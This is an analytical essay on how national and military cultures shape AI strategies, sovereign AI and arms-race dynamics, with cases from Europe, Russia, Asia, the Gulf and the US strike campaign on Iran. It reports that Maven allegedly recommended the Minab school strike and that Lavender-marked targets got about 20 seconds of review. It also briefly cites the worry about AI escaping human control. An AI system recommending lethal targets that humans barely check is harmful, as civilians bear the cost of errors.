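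In describing AI's future, German officials concentrated on manufacturing and promised to respect freedom and self-determination, while French officials favoured medicine and clean transport, and President Macron spoke of a European renaissance. France and Germany have similar wealth, belong to the same military alliance and are subject to the same EU law, so these factors can't explain the difference. Culture could explain it, but so could the size of Germany's manufacturing industry.

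Bareis and Katzenbach stress that what governments say about AI does not translate directly into technology, because opponents resist and governments fall. Tran (2026) reviewed this field in *Who Can Change Course?* and concluded that policy texts are more reliable evidence of what governments intend than of what they carry out. For example, a government whose strategy promises AI for farmers may deliver very little of it.

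### The European Union

The EU, though not itself a state, makes law for its 27 member states. Its founders believed that shared markets and rules would keep the peace. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling French and German coal and steel to make war between the two countries materially impossible. Memories of dictatorship gave Europeans a reason to limit what governments and companies may do with personal information, and the German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970.

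The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, continues both traditions. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. European officials hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies follow EU rules everywhere because they want to sell in the EU's large market. The law does not cover military uses.

Since 2025, European governments have added sovereignty to these aims. The fullest account is *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…* (Bego, 2026), published by Chatham House, a think tank in London. It reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of the European cloud storage market. Europeans worried less about this when they trusted Washington, before the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, an American satellite network, and made threats over Greenland. In a poll in March 2026, 86% of Europeans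 thought it plausible that the American government would suddenly restrict their access to important technology. The Dutch defence ministry is now building its own cloud. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, citing Europe's strategic autonomy.

The EU has also loosened its rules. By May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was turning from regulation towards innovation. The EU later delayed parts of the AI Act because member states feared the law would hold back European companies. According to Bego, Europeans increasingly think that influence in the digital economy comes from controlling infrastructure rather than writing rules.

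That is a fast change for a belief that goes back to 1950, and new threats explain it better than culture does. Europeans may also have believed less firmly in rights than in markets and common rules. Faveri and Bhasin found that member states' strategies closely matched the EU's on regulation and the economy but diverged on human-centred values, which the EU presents as its speciality. The political scientist Daniel Mügge, whose work Tran cites, similarly found that European talk of AI sovereignty emphasised legal independence and competitiveness more than citizens' own control.

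### Russia

Russian leaders have long feared that their country would lose its place among the great powers if it fell behind in technology. Peter the Great brought in foreign shipbuilders and engineers. Stalin told factory managers in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. Vladimir Putin applied the same idea to AI in September 2017, when he told schoolchildren that whoever leads in it will rule the world.

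Russia's resources fall far short of this ambition. Its national AI strategy, which Putin revised in February 2024, sets a target for the country's supercomputers to reach a combined speed of one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. A single American supercomputer, Frontier, passed that speed in 2022. Russia's own digital ministry estimates that about 100,000 computer specialists left the country in the year it invaded Ukraine. Sanctions also prevent Russian companies from buying advanced chips legally.

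The Russian government also wants AI to help protect the regime. In November 2023 Putin complained that some Western AI systems ignored or cancelled Russian culture, and called their dominance in Russia unacceptable. A Russian model that keeps to the official view of the war in Ukraine is useful to him even if it performs worse than an American one.

Canada's economy is about as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, but its 2017 strategy concentrated on research and training, so wealth does not explain what Russia wants. The threat from NATO is a stronger alternative explanation, because Russia's quarrel with the alliance was well under way by 2017. But fear of NATO would justify better weapons and defences, and Putin was talking about rank among states. Bego notes that Russia's AI spending remains low by world standards, although its leaders believe AI could help them rebuild much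 of their armed forces. Inherited beliefs seem to explain why Russia is so ambitious, even though scarce resources seem to have kept it from achieving much of that ambition outside the military.

### Japan

Nearly 30% of Japanese people are 65 or older, and the workforce is shrinking. In 2016 the government introduced "Society 5.0", a vision of a country in which AI and robots would help with care, transport and other work where workers are scarce. In December 2025 it published an AI Basic Plan under the slogan of rebooting Japan through "Trustworthy AI". The government supports Japanese AI companies, subsidises domestic cloud computing, and regulates AI lightly to encourage innovation.

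Japan has too few workers and several of the world's leading robot makers, which is reason enough for its government to be interested in robots, though writers sometimes trace that interest to friendly fictional robots such as Astro Boy. The influence of culture is easier to see in Japanese researchers' refusal to do military research. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that its members would never take part in research for war. It repeated the declaration in 1967 and reaffirmed it in 2017. Many universities therefore avoided defence money that American universities routinely accept.

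That reluctance is weakening. According to Bego, Japan's government made it a priority in 2026 to direct public research money towards dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. She links this to the country's concern for economic security and its reassessment of the security policy it adopted after 1945.

### India

India's first AI strategy, published in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All", focused on health, farming, education, cities and transport. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, which funds shared computing power, Indian data and models that work in Indian languages. Its five-year budget is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion. That is about 0.4% of the at least $300 billion that large American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

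Independence from foreign powers is almost as important to Indian governments as development. Leaders of the independence movement urged Indians to buy Indian goods, and after 1947 the new state refused to join either side in the Cold War. The desire for independence grew stronger in the 1980s, when the United States would not sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted. The government set up its own research centre, which completed a supercomputer called PARAM in 1991. India has since built national systems for digital identity and payments that do not depend on foreign companies.

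India does not try to match American spending because its money is limited, but that does not explain why it builds things it could buy or use more cheaply from abroad. Poorer countries often choose the foreign option. GIGA, a German research institute, reports that people in Africa use DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, for education and agriculture. India's own systems are more affordable because they serve 1.4 billion people, but its preference for self-reliance is older than those systems.

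### The United Arab Emirates

Oil made the United Arab Emirates (UAE) rich within a lifetime, and its rulers are preparing for the time after oil. In 2015 Mohamed bin Zayed, now the president, said that in 50 years, when the country ships its last barrel, it should be able to celebrate. The Gulf had lost its main source of income before, when its pearl trade collapsed in the 1930s, during the Depression and after Japanese growers began selling cultured pearls.

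The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The country can offer cheap energy, land and capital, and it has too few citizens to build an economy on their labour alone.

Culture does little to explain the United Arab Emirates' investment in AI. Almost any government with plenty of money, a small population and a resource that will lose value would look for another source of income, and Saudi Arabia, in a similar position, is also investing heavily in AI. The alliance with the United States explains the choice of suppliers. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, used Chinese equipment but agreed to remove it after American officials objected, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

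### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are a closer match than any of these five cases. Both are wealthy democracies with ageing populations and strong electronics industries, and both host American troops and worry about China and North Korea. Companies in both countries have made military equipment for decades. But the South Korean government has long drawn the technology sector into that work, while the Japanese government made dual-use research a priority for public funding only in 2026. Bego describes a partnership led by the South Korean government with the country's largest companies, which first joined mainly for patriotic reasons. They now also have a commercial motive, because South Korea exports weapons to Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

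Both countries are allied with the United States today, so the alliance's history explains the difference better than its present state does. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. South Koreans learned that an ally might leave, and President Park Chung-hee responded by building up a domestic arms industry. Japan kept the American protection it had relied on since the occupation, and the Japanese learned that they could prosper while spending little on defence. Japan also kept its constitution, drafted largely by American officials, which renounces war. Each country's strategic culture therefore partly reflects its earlier place in the alliance, which makes it hard to separate the effects of culture from those of the alliance.

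South Korea and Japan also face different levels of threat. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and the Korean War ended in an armistice rather than a peace treaty, while Japan is separated from North Korea by sea. But the threat to Japan had been growing for years before its policy on research changed. North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, yet Japan's scientists reaffirmed their position in 2017. Culture probably delayed Japan's response without preventing it. If so, inherited beliefs affect when a state brings AI into its defence industry more than whether it does.

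### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to build or run the AI it depends on without another state's permission. Few governments seek complete independence, and Bego thinks only China might achieve it. The EU wants some capability of its own at every level, from chips to applications. Countries such as Brazil, Pakistan and Vietnam have narrower aims. They buy from both American and Chinese suppliers, use free models, develop a speciality, or keep domestic control of only the systems most important to national security.

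*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's AI sovereignty by the share of its AI computing power, and of the frontier models available to it, that comes from its own resources. The paper draws a comparison with air power, where a country that buys foreign fighter aircraft may have a strong air force but depends on the seller for as long as it flies them.

The comparison is apt, but a simple share can mislead because, as Tran points out, a model hosted at home may still need foreign chips, software and updates. The legal right to stop using a system is also of little use without an alternative. Tran imagines a hospital whose oversight committee can order it to suspend an AI system, but which has no safe way to care for patients without it. The Abu Dhabi campus's data centres will be in the UAE, but they will run on American chips that need American export licences,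 so the country will have much less sovereignty than its computing power suggests.

A state can pursue sovereign AI without joining an arms race. India's payment system threatens nobody, and a Dutch military cloud does not make the United States less safe. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that states are in two separate contests with different rules and stakes, rather than all following the same path at different speeds. Most governments that want sovereign AI are trying to avoid coercion by a stronger country, and they can do so without catching up with it.

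### How defence money could draw in other states

Bego explains how governments that mainly want growth could still end up competing over security. One reason is that defence budgets can fund technology that private investors will not. European start-ups often struggle to raise enough money to expand, and some move to the United States. A defence ministry can give such a company its first large order, and the company's engineers may later use the same work in civilian products. British ministers now speak of a "defence dividend" of jobs and growth.

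Private investment has followed public spending. By one estimate, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. By another estimate, venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU rose by about 80% in a year. A government may begin such spending to help its industry, but the companies it supports then have reason to emphasise military threats and lobby for more orders.

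Close ties between companies and armed forces also make foreigners suspicious. American officials treat most Chinese technology as potentially military because the Chinese government expects private companies to help modernise the army. As American AI companies take on more defence work, customers elsewhere may come to see them in the same way. Some already choose a more expensive or less advanced product from a supplier they trust, accepting what Bego calls a "sovereignty premium". In 2025 the European satellite company Eutelsat won new orders even though Starlink's network was much more developed. The United States resists such choices, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would take a negative view of European attempts to exclude American companies from defence contracts.

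A fall in the stock market could strengthen these ties. If investors decide that AI companies have spent too much on data centres, the companies may present themselves as vital to national security and ask governments for support. Bego also sees an opposite effect, as demand could move towards cheaper open models, which would help countries that care more about using AI than building the most advanced systems.

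India and Japan have moved in the direction she describes. Indian military technology seemed to perform poorly in the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, and the Indian government then launched a technology fund and expanded a programme for defence start-ups. The fighting gave the government a reason to use India's civilian technology industry for defence, as did its older wish for independence from American and Russian weapons.

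Clancy and Naugle set out how such a process could become an arms race. In their model, a country first expands its AI with its own electricity, water, chips and skilled workers, then turns to foreign suppliers when these run short. A race can start when leaders begin to judge their position by a rival's AI power instead of by their own needs. Each side then has a reason to build faster and to disrupt the other's supplies through export controls, cyberattacks or bombing. The model is a diagram of possible causes, with no data on how strong each one is. Clancy and Naugle also assume from the start that AI will become an instrument of national power, which is much of what they would need to prove.

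Bego calls her conclusions speculative, and she leaves AGI out of the study. She has good evidence that money is moving into defence AI, but weaker evidence that smaller states are about to challenge the leaders. American companies attracted about 75% of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, while companies in the EU attracted 6%. EU defence spending reached about €381 billion that year, nearly double the figure a decade earlier. That is average growth of about 7% a year before inflation, below Wallace's threshold for an arms race, although much of the rise came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. European governments most want to replace American technology, and they are buying European cloud services for that reason. They are buying weapons, however, because of Russia rather than the United States.

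In early 2026, as part of a wider war, Iran attacked American-owned data centres in Gulf Arab countries. Bego thinks Iran wanted to hamper military operations and undermine these countries' plans to diversify their economies through AI. Ukraine has since sent drone specialists to help the Gulf countries defend themselves.

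## How military culture shapes the use of AI in armed forces

Officers decide how to use the AI that their governments buy, and they bring habits from earlier weapons and wars to those decisions. Farrell and Payne argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture* that culture affects military AI within organisations, within nations and internationally. Culture can therefore make armies similar as well as different.

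### Services, nations and shared norms

Armed services differ in which roles they value most. Pilots have long held most of the top posts in the US Air Force, and for years officers who flew drones remotely were less likely to win promotion. Such a service will probably accept software that helps pilots sooner than software that replaces them. Estonia's citizens vote and pay taxes online, but its army has been slow to adopt AI because it is conservative and busy filling ordinary gaps in its equipment.

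Officers in different services may also share national beliefs, such as the American confidence in superior technology. Culture between states includes shared norms about which weapons are acceptable. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. No such treaty covers AI, although the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Farrell and Payne think common ideas about acceptable and effective military AI may develop among groups of states and scientists, and eventually worldwide.

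These influences can conflict. A navy may resist an autonomous ship that its government wants and no international norm forbids. Anyone who uses culture to explain military AI therefore has to specify whose culture they mean.

### The precedent of precision weapons

Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) examines how three armed forces responded to precision weapons. In the late 1970s the United States began combining missiles that could steer themselves, sensors that could find targets far behind the front, and computers that linked the two. William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, wanted to avoid having to "compete tank for tank, missile for missile" with the Soviet Union. For about a decade, American officers treated the new weapons as a way to make their existing forces more effective.

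Soviet officers, whose tanks were the intended targets, thought the combination would change war. They called it a "reconnaissance-strike complex" and expected it to be almost as destructive as nuclear weapons. American officials could read much of this theory, including an important Soviet book that the CIA translated in 1974, but most analysts searched such writings for news about Soviet equipment. Adamsky adds in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* that when senior Pentagon officials learned that the American weapons worried Moscow, they concluded that they should buy more. Only the Office of Net Assessment, a small group of Pentagon analysts under Andrew Marshall, studied the theory closely, and in 1992 it concluded that the Soviet officers had been right.

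The Israelis were the first to fight in the new way. In 1982 their air force used drones, sensors and guided missiles to destroy most of the Syrian anti-aircraft batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa valley. They developed a theory of this kind of warfare only afterwards. According to Crosbie (2010), in *Book Review/Compte Rendu*, the theory spread through the army in fashionable postmodern language that few officers understood, with disastrous results.

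Adamsky attributes the different sequences to how people in each society tend to think. In Crosbie's summary, he divides nations into those whose people reason about whole situations, such as Russia and Israel, and those whose people break problems into parts, such as the United States. Crosbie objects that Marshall's analysts were Americans too, and that the culture of particular organisations would explain more. The classification also groups Russians with Israelis, although the Russian army had the theory but lacked the weapons, while the Israeli army used the weapons without a theory.

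A simpler explanation than culture, that each army did what its position allowed, fits the Soviet side better than the American. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review* (2010) points out that the Soviet Union lacked the means to put its theory into practice. Its officers could not buy enough of the weapons, but as the likely victims they had good reason to think hard about them. Position does not explain why American officers ignored a theory that their own government had translated, and culture is a more convincing explanation for that.

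The precedent suggests that the country with the best AI may not be the first to understand what it does to war. But precision weapons came from government programmes that rivals struggled to copy, while companies now sell or give away much of the AI that armies use, so a country can obtain the technology and develop a theory at about the same time. The 1991 Gulf War also gave Marshall's analysts evidence that the Soviet theory worked. No war has yet provided such evidence for the grander theories about AI, and Crosbie warns that imaginative theorists do not necessarily predict well.

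### What armies want from AI

American commanders mainly want AI to help them find and strike targets faster with the forces they already have. The Pentagon has spent years trying to connect the sensors and weapons of every service in one network, and it uses AI to sort the data. This approach resembles the early American use of precision weapons, though on a larger scale.

The Chinese army expects AI to bring "intelligentised" warfare, a new stage in the history of war. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian military writing from 2014 to 2024. Chinese theorists usually divide history into the ages of blades, firearms, machines and information networks, and the army and Party leadership define the current one. They currently place the world in the information age, with intelligentised warfare just beginning. In the next age, armies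 would fight for "supremacy of intelligence" by having better algorithms and data and by confusing enemy decision-makers.

Many Chinese writers see this as an opportunity. If large ships and piloted aircraft matter less, China could challenge American dominance after transforming only a small part of its forces. Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University expects autonomous weapons to make war less expensive and less deadly, leading strong states to use force more often. He imagines great powers fighting limited wars with robots at sea or in deserts, far from cities. The United States and China would take a great risk if they relied on such a war staying limited.

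Russian writers also expect a revolution, and some think AI could make weapons 5 to 15 times as effective. But they are more concerned with old problems such as nuclear deterrence, control of information and Russia's standing as a great power. They fear that AI could help an enemy destroy Russia's leadership or nuclear forces in a first strike. They usually want AI to support commanders, whereas Chinese writers look forward to a "hybrid intelligence" of people and machines working together.

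Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russia and China have similar views of intelligent warfare but do not yet have a shared concept of it. Russia's dependence on Chinese technology, and China's wish to learn from the fighting in Ukraine, could bring them closer. The remaining differences may not all come from culture. Both military traditions have Marxist roots and both countries measure themselves against the United States, but Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China may be more hopeful because its power is rising. Their evidence comes mostly from journals, and they note that before 2022 many Russian theorists thought armed force was becoming less central to war, while the Russian army went on preparing for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence.

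Israeli commanders use AI mainly for intelligence, air defence and unmanned systems. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) quotes Yaron Sarig, who runs the ministry's AI and autonomy programme, saying Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems". He was promoting his own programme, and "autonomous" can describe a drone that only flies itself or one that chooses what to attack.

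### How much commanders delegate

None of the four governments has announced that machines may generally decide whom to kill, but they differ in how far they would allow it. The Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot.

The Chinese theorists Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, whom Puranen and Kukkola cite, expect AI to handle routine work such as intelligence analysis until about 2030. They expect small swarms of drones to fight with less and less human control around 2050, and AGI to command whole formations at some later date. The Communist Party may find this hard to accept, because it has political officers share command with military officers to keep control of the army. It might distrust software that makes decisions, or it might trust software more than it trusts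 generals.

Russian writers expect fully autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop, and they have discussed the ethical risks. They prefer AI in a supporting role, which suits an army that already concentrates decisions at the top.

Israel has probably delegated the most to AI in practice. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how two systems, Gospel and Lavender, recommended targets on an unprecedented scale and raised fears of mistaken identity. In 2024 one Israeli officer told the magazine +972 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before approving an attack. The army replied that such systems only help analysts, who have to check each target themselves. If the officer's account is right, a person was formally in charge but relied mostly on the software to choose targets. Commanders chose that arrangement when they decided how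 much checking a strike needed, and they could have required more without changing the software.

### Theory and experience

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have had to learn from other countries' wars. For example, a Chinese military textbook traces how the share of American strikes carried out by drones has grown since the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. This inexperience may explain the Chinese interest in theory just as well as any tradition does. Russia has fought far more recently, and the war in Ukraine has turned its theorists' attention back to how to win large conventional wars.

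American forces have fought often, but the Senate Appropriations Committee, in its statement on the 2027 budget, complained of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine. *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023) describes Israel's reliance on informal ties between soldiers, companies and researchers. These ties help new systems reach Israeli units quickly, though the country still uses less of its civilian technology than it could. *The IDF's Cult of Technology*, in American Affairs, blames excessive faith in technology for the failure of Israel's border defences on 7 October 2023.

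Armies that are fighting, or expect to fight soon, seem to use AI first and write the doctrine later, whatever their culture. India deployed an AI air-defence network called Akashteer in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures, according to Perry World House, and Ukraine has moved new drone software from prototype to battle within a single campaign. Israelis also use their technology before they have much theory, as they did in the pattern Adamsky described. Americans again have the most advanced technology, and the Chinese could be seen in the Soviet role, but the examples of India and Ukraine suggest that culture may not explain Israel's approach.

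### Maven and the Minab school strike

American practice became much more visible after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders used the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The system then proposes which unit should attack a target, by what route and with which weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems.

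The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how much the campaign depended on AI, since the United States also had many aircraft and missiles, as well as target lists it had prepared over decades. The role of Anthropic's Claude within Maven is also uncertain. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank lists of targets, while Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents.

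On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land once part of a military base. Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They thought the site had probably been on a list analysts compiled long before the war, and that reviewers had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. They said military AI was mostly for finding moving or unknown targets.

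Later reports gave AI a larger role in the strike. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review who blamed the strike on outdated images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that intelligence databases were not properly connected and that nobody acted on a note identifying the school.

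These accounts can all be true. Analysts may have left an old record uncorrected, Maven may have presented the site as a target, and the reviewers may have had too little time or information to notice the mistake. Egypt Independent reported that in April investigators sent their findings to the American command for the region. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the findings' release in July. The findings were still unpublished in October.

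Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Palantir has had time to improve the system since then. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, where the problem was knowing what a building was used for, rather than recognising it.

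The staff cuts are better evidence of military culture. Some of the cuts were to the office responsible for protecting civilians, and in his January strategy Hegseth had treated slowness as a greater danger than imperfect AI. Leaders who believe this will tend to see people who check targets as a cause of delay. After the reports on the databases, the Pentagon announced a new programme for AI agents. This was a characteristically American response, but it could help, because a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

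### What makes armies alike

Armies copy each other. In *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, Lorber (2026) asked what Israel should learn from the American use of AI in Iran. Sapir's *What the Pentagon Can Learn from the IDF* (2026) recommended that Americans adopt the Israeli habit of learning and experimenting quickly. The Chinese army is building a network much like the American one, and South Korea based the plan for its defence AI centre on American and British examples. Imitation can also go wrong, as when Taiwan ambitiously copied an American project in which AI flew simulated fighter aircraft, without understanding it well enough.

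Shared suppliers have a similar effect. Australia, Britain, Germany, the United States and several other countries use command software from the Danish company Systematic. A military that buys such a system, or an American F-35 fighter, also gets the designers' ideas about what information a commander should see and which tasks to automate.

War may be the strongest influence on how armed forces use AI. Russia and Ukraine use it for almost the same purposes, including reconnaissance, analysing data, guiding drones and directing fire. Each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their operators, so both have a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without an operator. But Ukrainian drone companies told the Air Force Times that they still leave the final decision to a person. One developer said automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets because soldiers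 camouflage them.

Nearly every army that has adopted AI still uses it mainly to do existing jobs better, with a person formally in charge. Cultural differences have so far affected the details of this approach more than the approach itself. Even so, armies can draw different lessons from the same war. Puranen and Kukkola found that some theorists took the war in Ukraine as proof that large conventional attacks are futile and that states should rely on cyberattacks and psychological pressure. Others concluded that mass still wins if it consists of drones.

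### Whether military AI is an arms race

American plans for autonomous weapons have grown rapidly. In *The war already taught us what AI can't do*, Cohen puts funding for the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at $54.6 billion, a rise of 24,000% in a year. That implies a previous budget of about $230 million, so the percentage is high in large part because the programme started small.

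The Pentagon did not yet have most of the money that Cohen calls a commitment. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June it was considering cuts to expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if Congress refused a separate $350 billion for defence. Hegseth was still asking for money in October, as Oliverio reported, probably for largely the same purpose. The Senate committee doubted this way of paying for weapons and wrote that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve its aims. It moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into the regular budget, though only part of that was for drones.

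The Pentagon's willingness to give up older weapons shows how seriously it takes autonomous ones. It also means that spending on autonomous weapons could rise sharply while the total defence budget barely changed, and Wallace's test for an arms race would not detect the increase. Owen West is leading the work to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which may make the change last because its officers will depend on autonomous weapons for their careers, as Air Force pilots once depended on piloted aircraft.

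Rivalry with China is one cause of the American build-up. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later took it over. But the Pentagon has also been learning from Ukraine and Iran, so China may not be the main reason for the latest increase.

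The Chinese side is harder to judge. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, the same rate as in the previous two years. That is faster than Wallace's normal growth but below his threshold for an arms race. American officials believe that China spends much more than it announces, and China publishes no total for military AI. Chinese officers watch the United States, and one writer expected unmanned systems to make up 60% of American forces by 2030. But there is no public evidence that China has sped up its own programme because of the recent American requests.

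On this evidence, American and Chinese military AI does not yet meet the definition of an arms race. Autonomous weapons come closest, and they would meet it if Congress provided the money and China expanded its own programme mainly in response. Russia and Ukraine already respond to each other this way. When one side improves its jamming, the other changes its frequencies, runs a fibre-optic cable to the drone or adds software that follows a target without a signal, and the first side then looks for a countermeasure. Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for states at peace, but this drone competition otherwise fits the definition much better than anything known about the United States and China.

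## How rivals read each other's intentions

In an arms race, each government responds to what it believes its rival is doing, and that belief may be wrong. Two states that want different things from AI can therefore end up racing even if neither planned to.

Suppose one government builds large computing centres so that its factories can use AI. A rival's officials can see the buildings but don't know their purpose. In the rival's own country, companies use such centres mainly to train frontier models, so the officials prepare for the worst by restricting chip sales and speeding up their own military programmes. Officials in the first country know they threatened nobody, so they take the restrictions as proof that the rival wants to keep them weak. They put more money into domestic chips and give the army a share of the computing power. The rival's officials now have better evidence for their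 suspicion, partly because of their own actions.

### The spiral model and ethnocentrism

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In this model, leaders who arm only for defence tend to assume that everyone can see this. When a rival arms in response, they rule out fear as the reason and conclude that the rival must be planning an attack. A security dilemma can exist without this mistake, because even leaders who understand each other's fears can't be sure what a rival will do with its weapons later.

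Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model, in which war comes from an ambitious state that thinks its opponents are weak. Writers usually illustrate the spiral model with the years before 1914 and the deterrence model with the 1930s, when Hitler answered concessions with new demands. The models imply opposite policies, since reassurance calms a frightened rival but encourages an ambitious one. Jervis did not think either model was always right. A government has to judge which kind of rival it faces, and it can't tell from the rival's weapons alone because both kinds buy them.

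Ken Booth, a British scholar of strategy, examined the source of such misjudgements in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979). He warned against judging other societies by the assumptions of one's own, and thought strategists had studied weapons more closely than the people who might use them. Ethnocentrism includes the mirror-imaging that worried Snyder, but it can also make foreigners seem completely alien. Either way, strategists lose sight of how their own country looks from abroad. If they can't imagine it as frightening, they are likely to mistake a rival's fear for hostility.

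### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was gaining a large lead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets tested one in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket, the R-7, to launch Sputnik that October. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes found few missiles, but this reassured few people because the planes could photograph only part of the country.

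Intelligence analysts relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. They assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large force as soon as they could get one.

| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | perhaps 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |
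| Actual number in 1961, by most later accounts | 4 |

The R-7 needed a huge launch pad and hours of preparation, so the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful while they worked on a better missile. The analysts' guess about Soviet industry was reasonable, but they misjudged what the Soviet leaders intended to do.

Some Americans had reasons to prefer high estimates of the Soviet missile force. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Satellite photographs largely ended the dispute in 1961, but Kennedy's administration continued a build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was ahead. A year later Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to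 Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

Americans responded to a Soviet build-up that was barely happening, and their response helped cause a real one. But the spiral model explains only part of this, because Khrushchev wanted Americans to overestimate him. His boasts contributed to their mistake, as did their own assumptions.

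Foreigners can observe Chinese AI better than Americans could observe Soviet missiles in 1958. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, and satellites can photograph data centres. But it is harder to tell what the models and data centres are for. An intercontinental missile has one main use, while the same data centre can run hospital software, train a frontier model or help to plan a war. An estimate of what China could build if it tried is therefore even weaker evidence of Chinese intentions than the 1958 forecasts were of Soviet ones.

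### The argument that America cannot slow down

People who worry about AI safety often make an argument that Thompson sets out in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it can't slow down unless China does; China won't slow down; therefore, America can't.

The claim that China won't slow down rests on a reading of Chinese intentions. Thompson has often heard people in the AI industry begin a defense of American strategy with "I'm not a China expert, but". The claim also confuses what China is doing now with what it would do if America offered to slow down too. Chinese companies are not slowing down now, and several want AGI, although their government has not made it a national target. But the argument depends on how China would respond to such an offer, which neither government has tested.

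Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, suggested to Thompson that science fiction about life after AGI had deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. He mentioned Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games* and called the idea "sort of a hot take". If he is right, Americans may be expecting China to race for a goal that Americans first encountered in novels, which would be ethnocentrism of the kind Booth described.

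The claim that America can't slow down alone depends largely on what happens to a country that falls behind. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to press on although both would be better off holding back. But he doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep it permanently subservient. Sheehan said nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. If they are right, falling behind would harm a country but not destroy it, and a country could reasonably exercise some caution without waiting for its rival to do the same.

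Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also weakened the argument that competition leaves American developers no choice. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. It is easier, however, for one company to pause than for a country.

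### Whether talk of a race creates one

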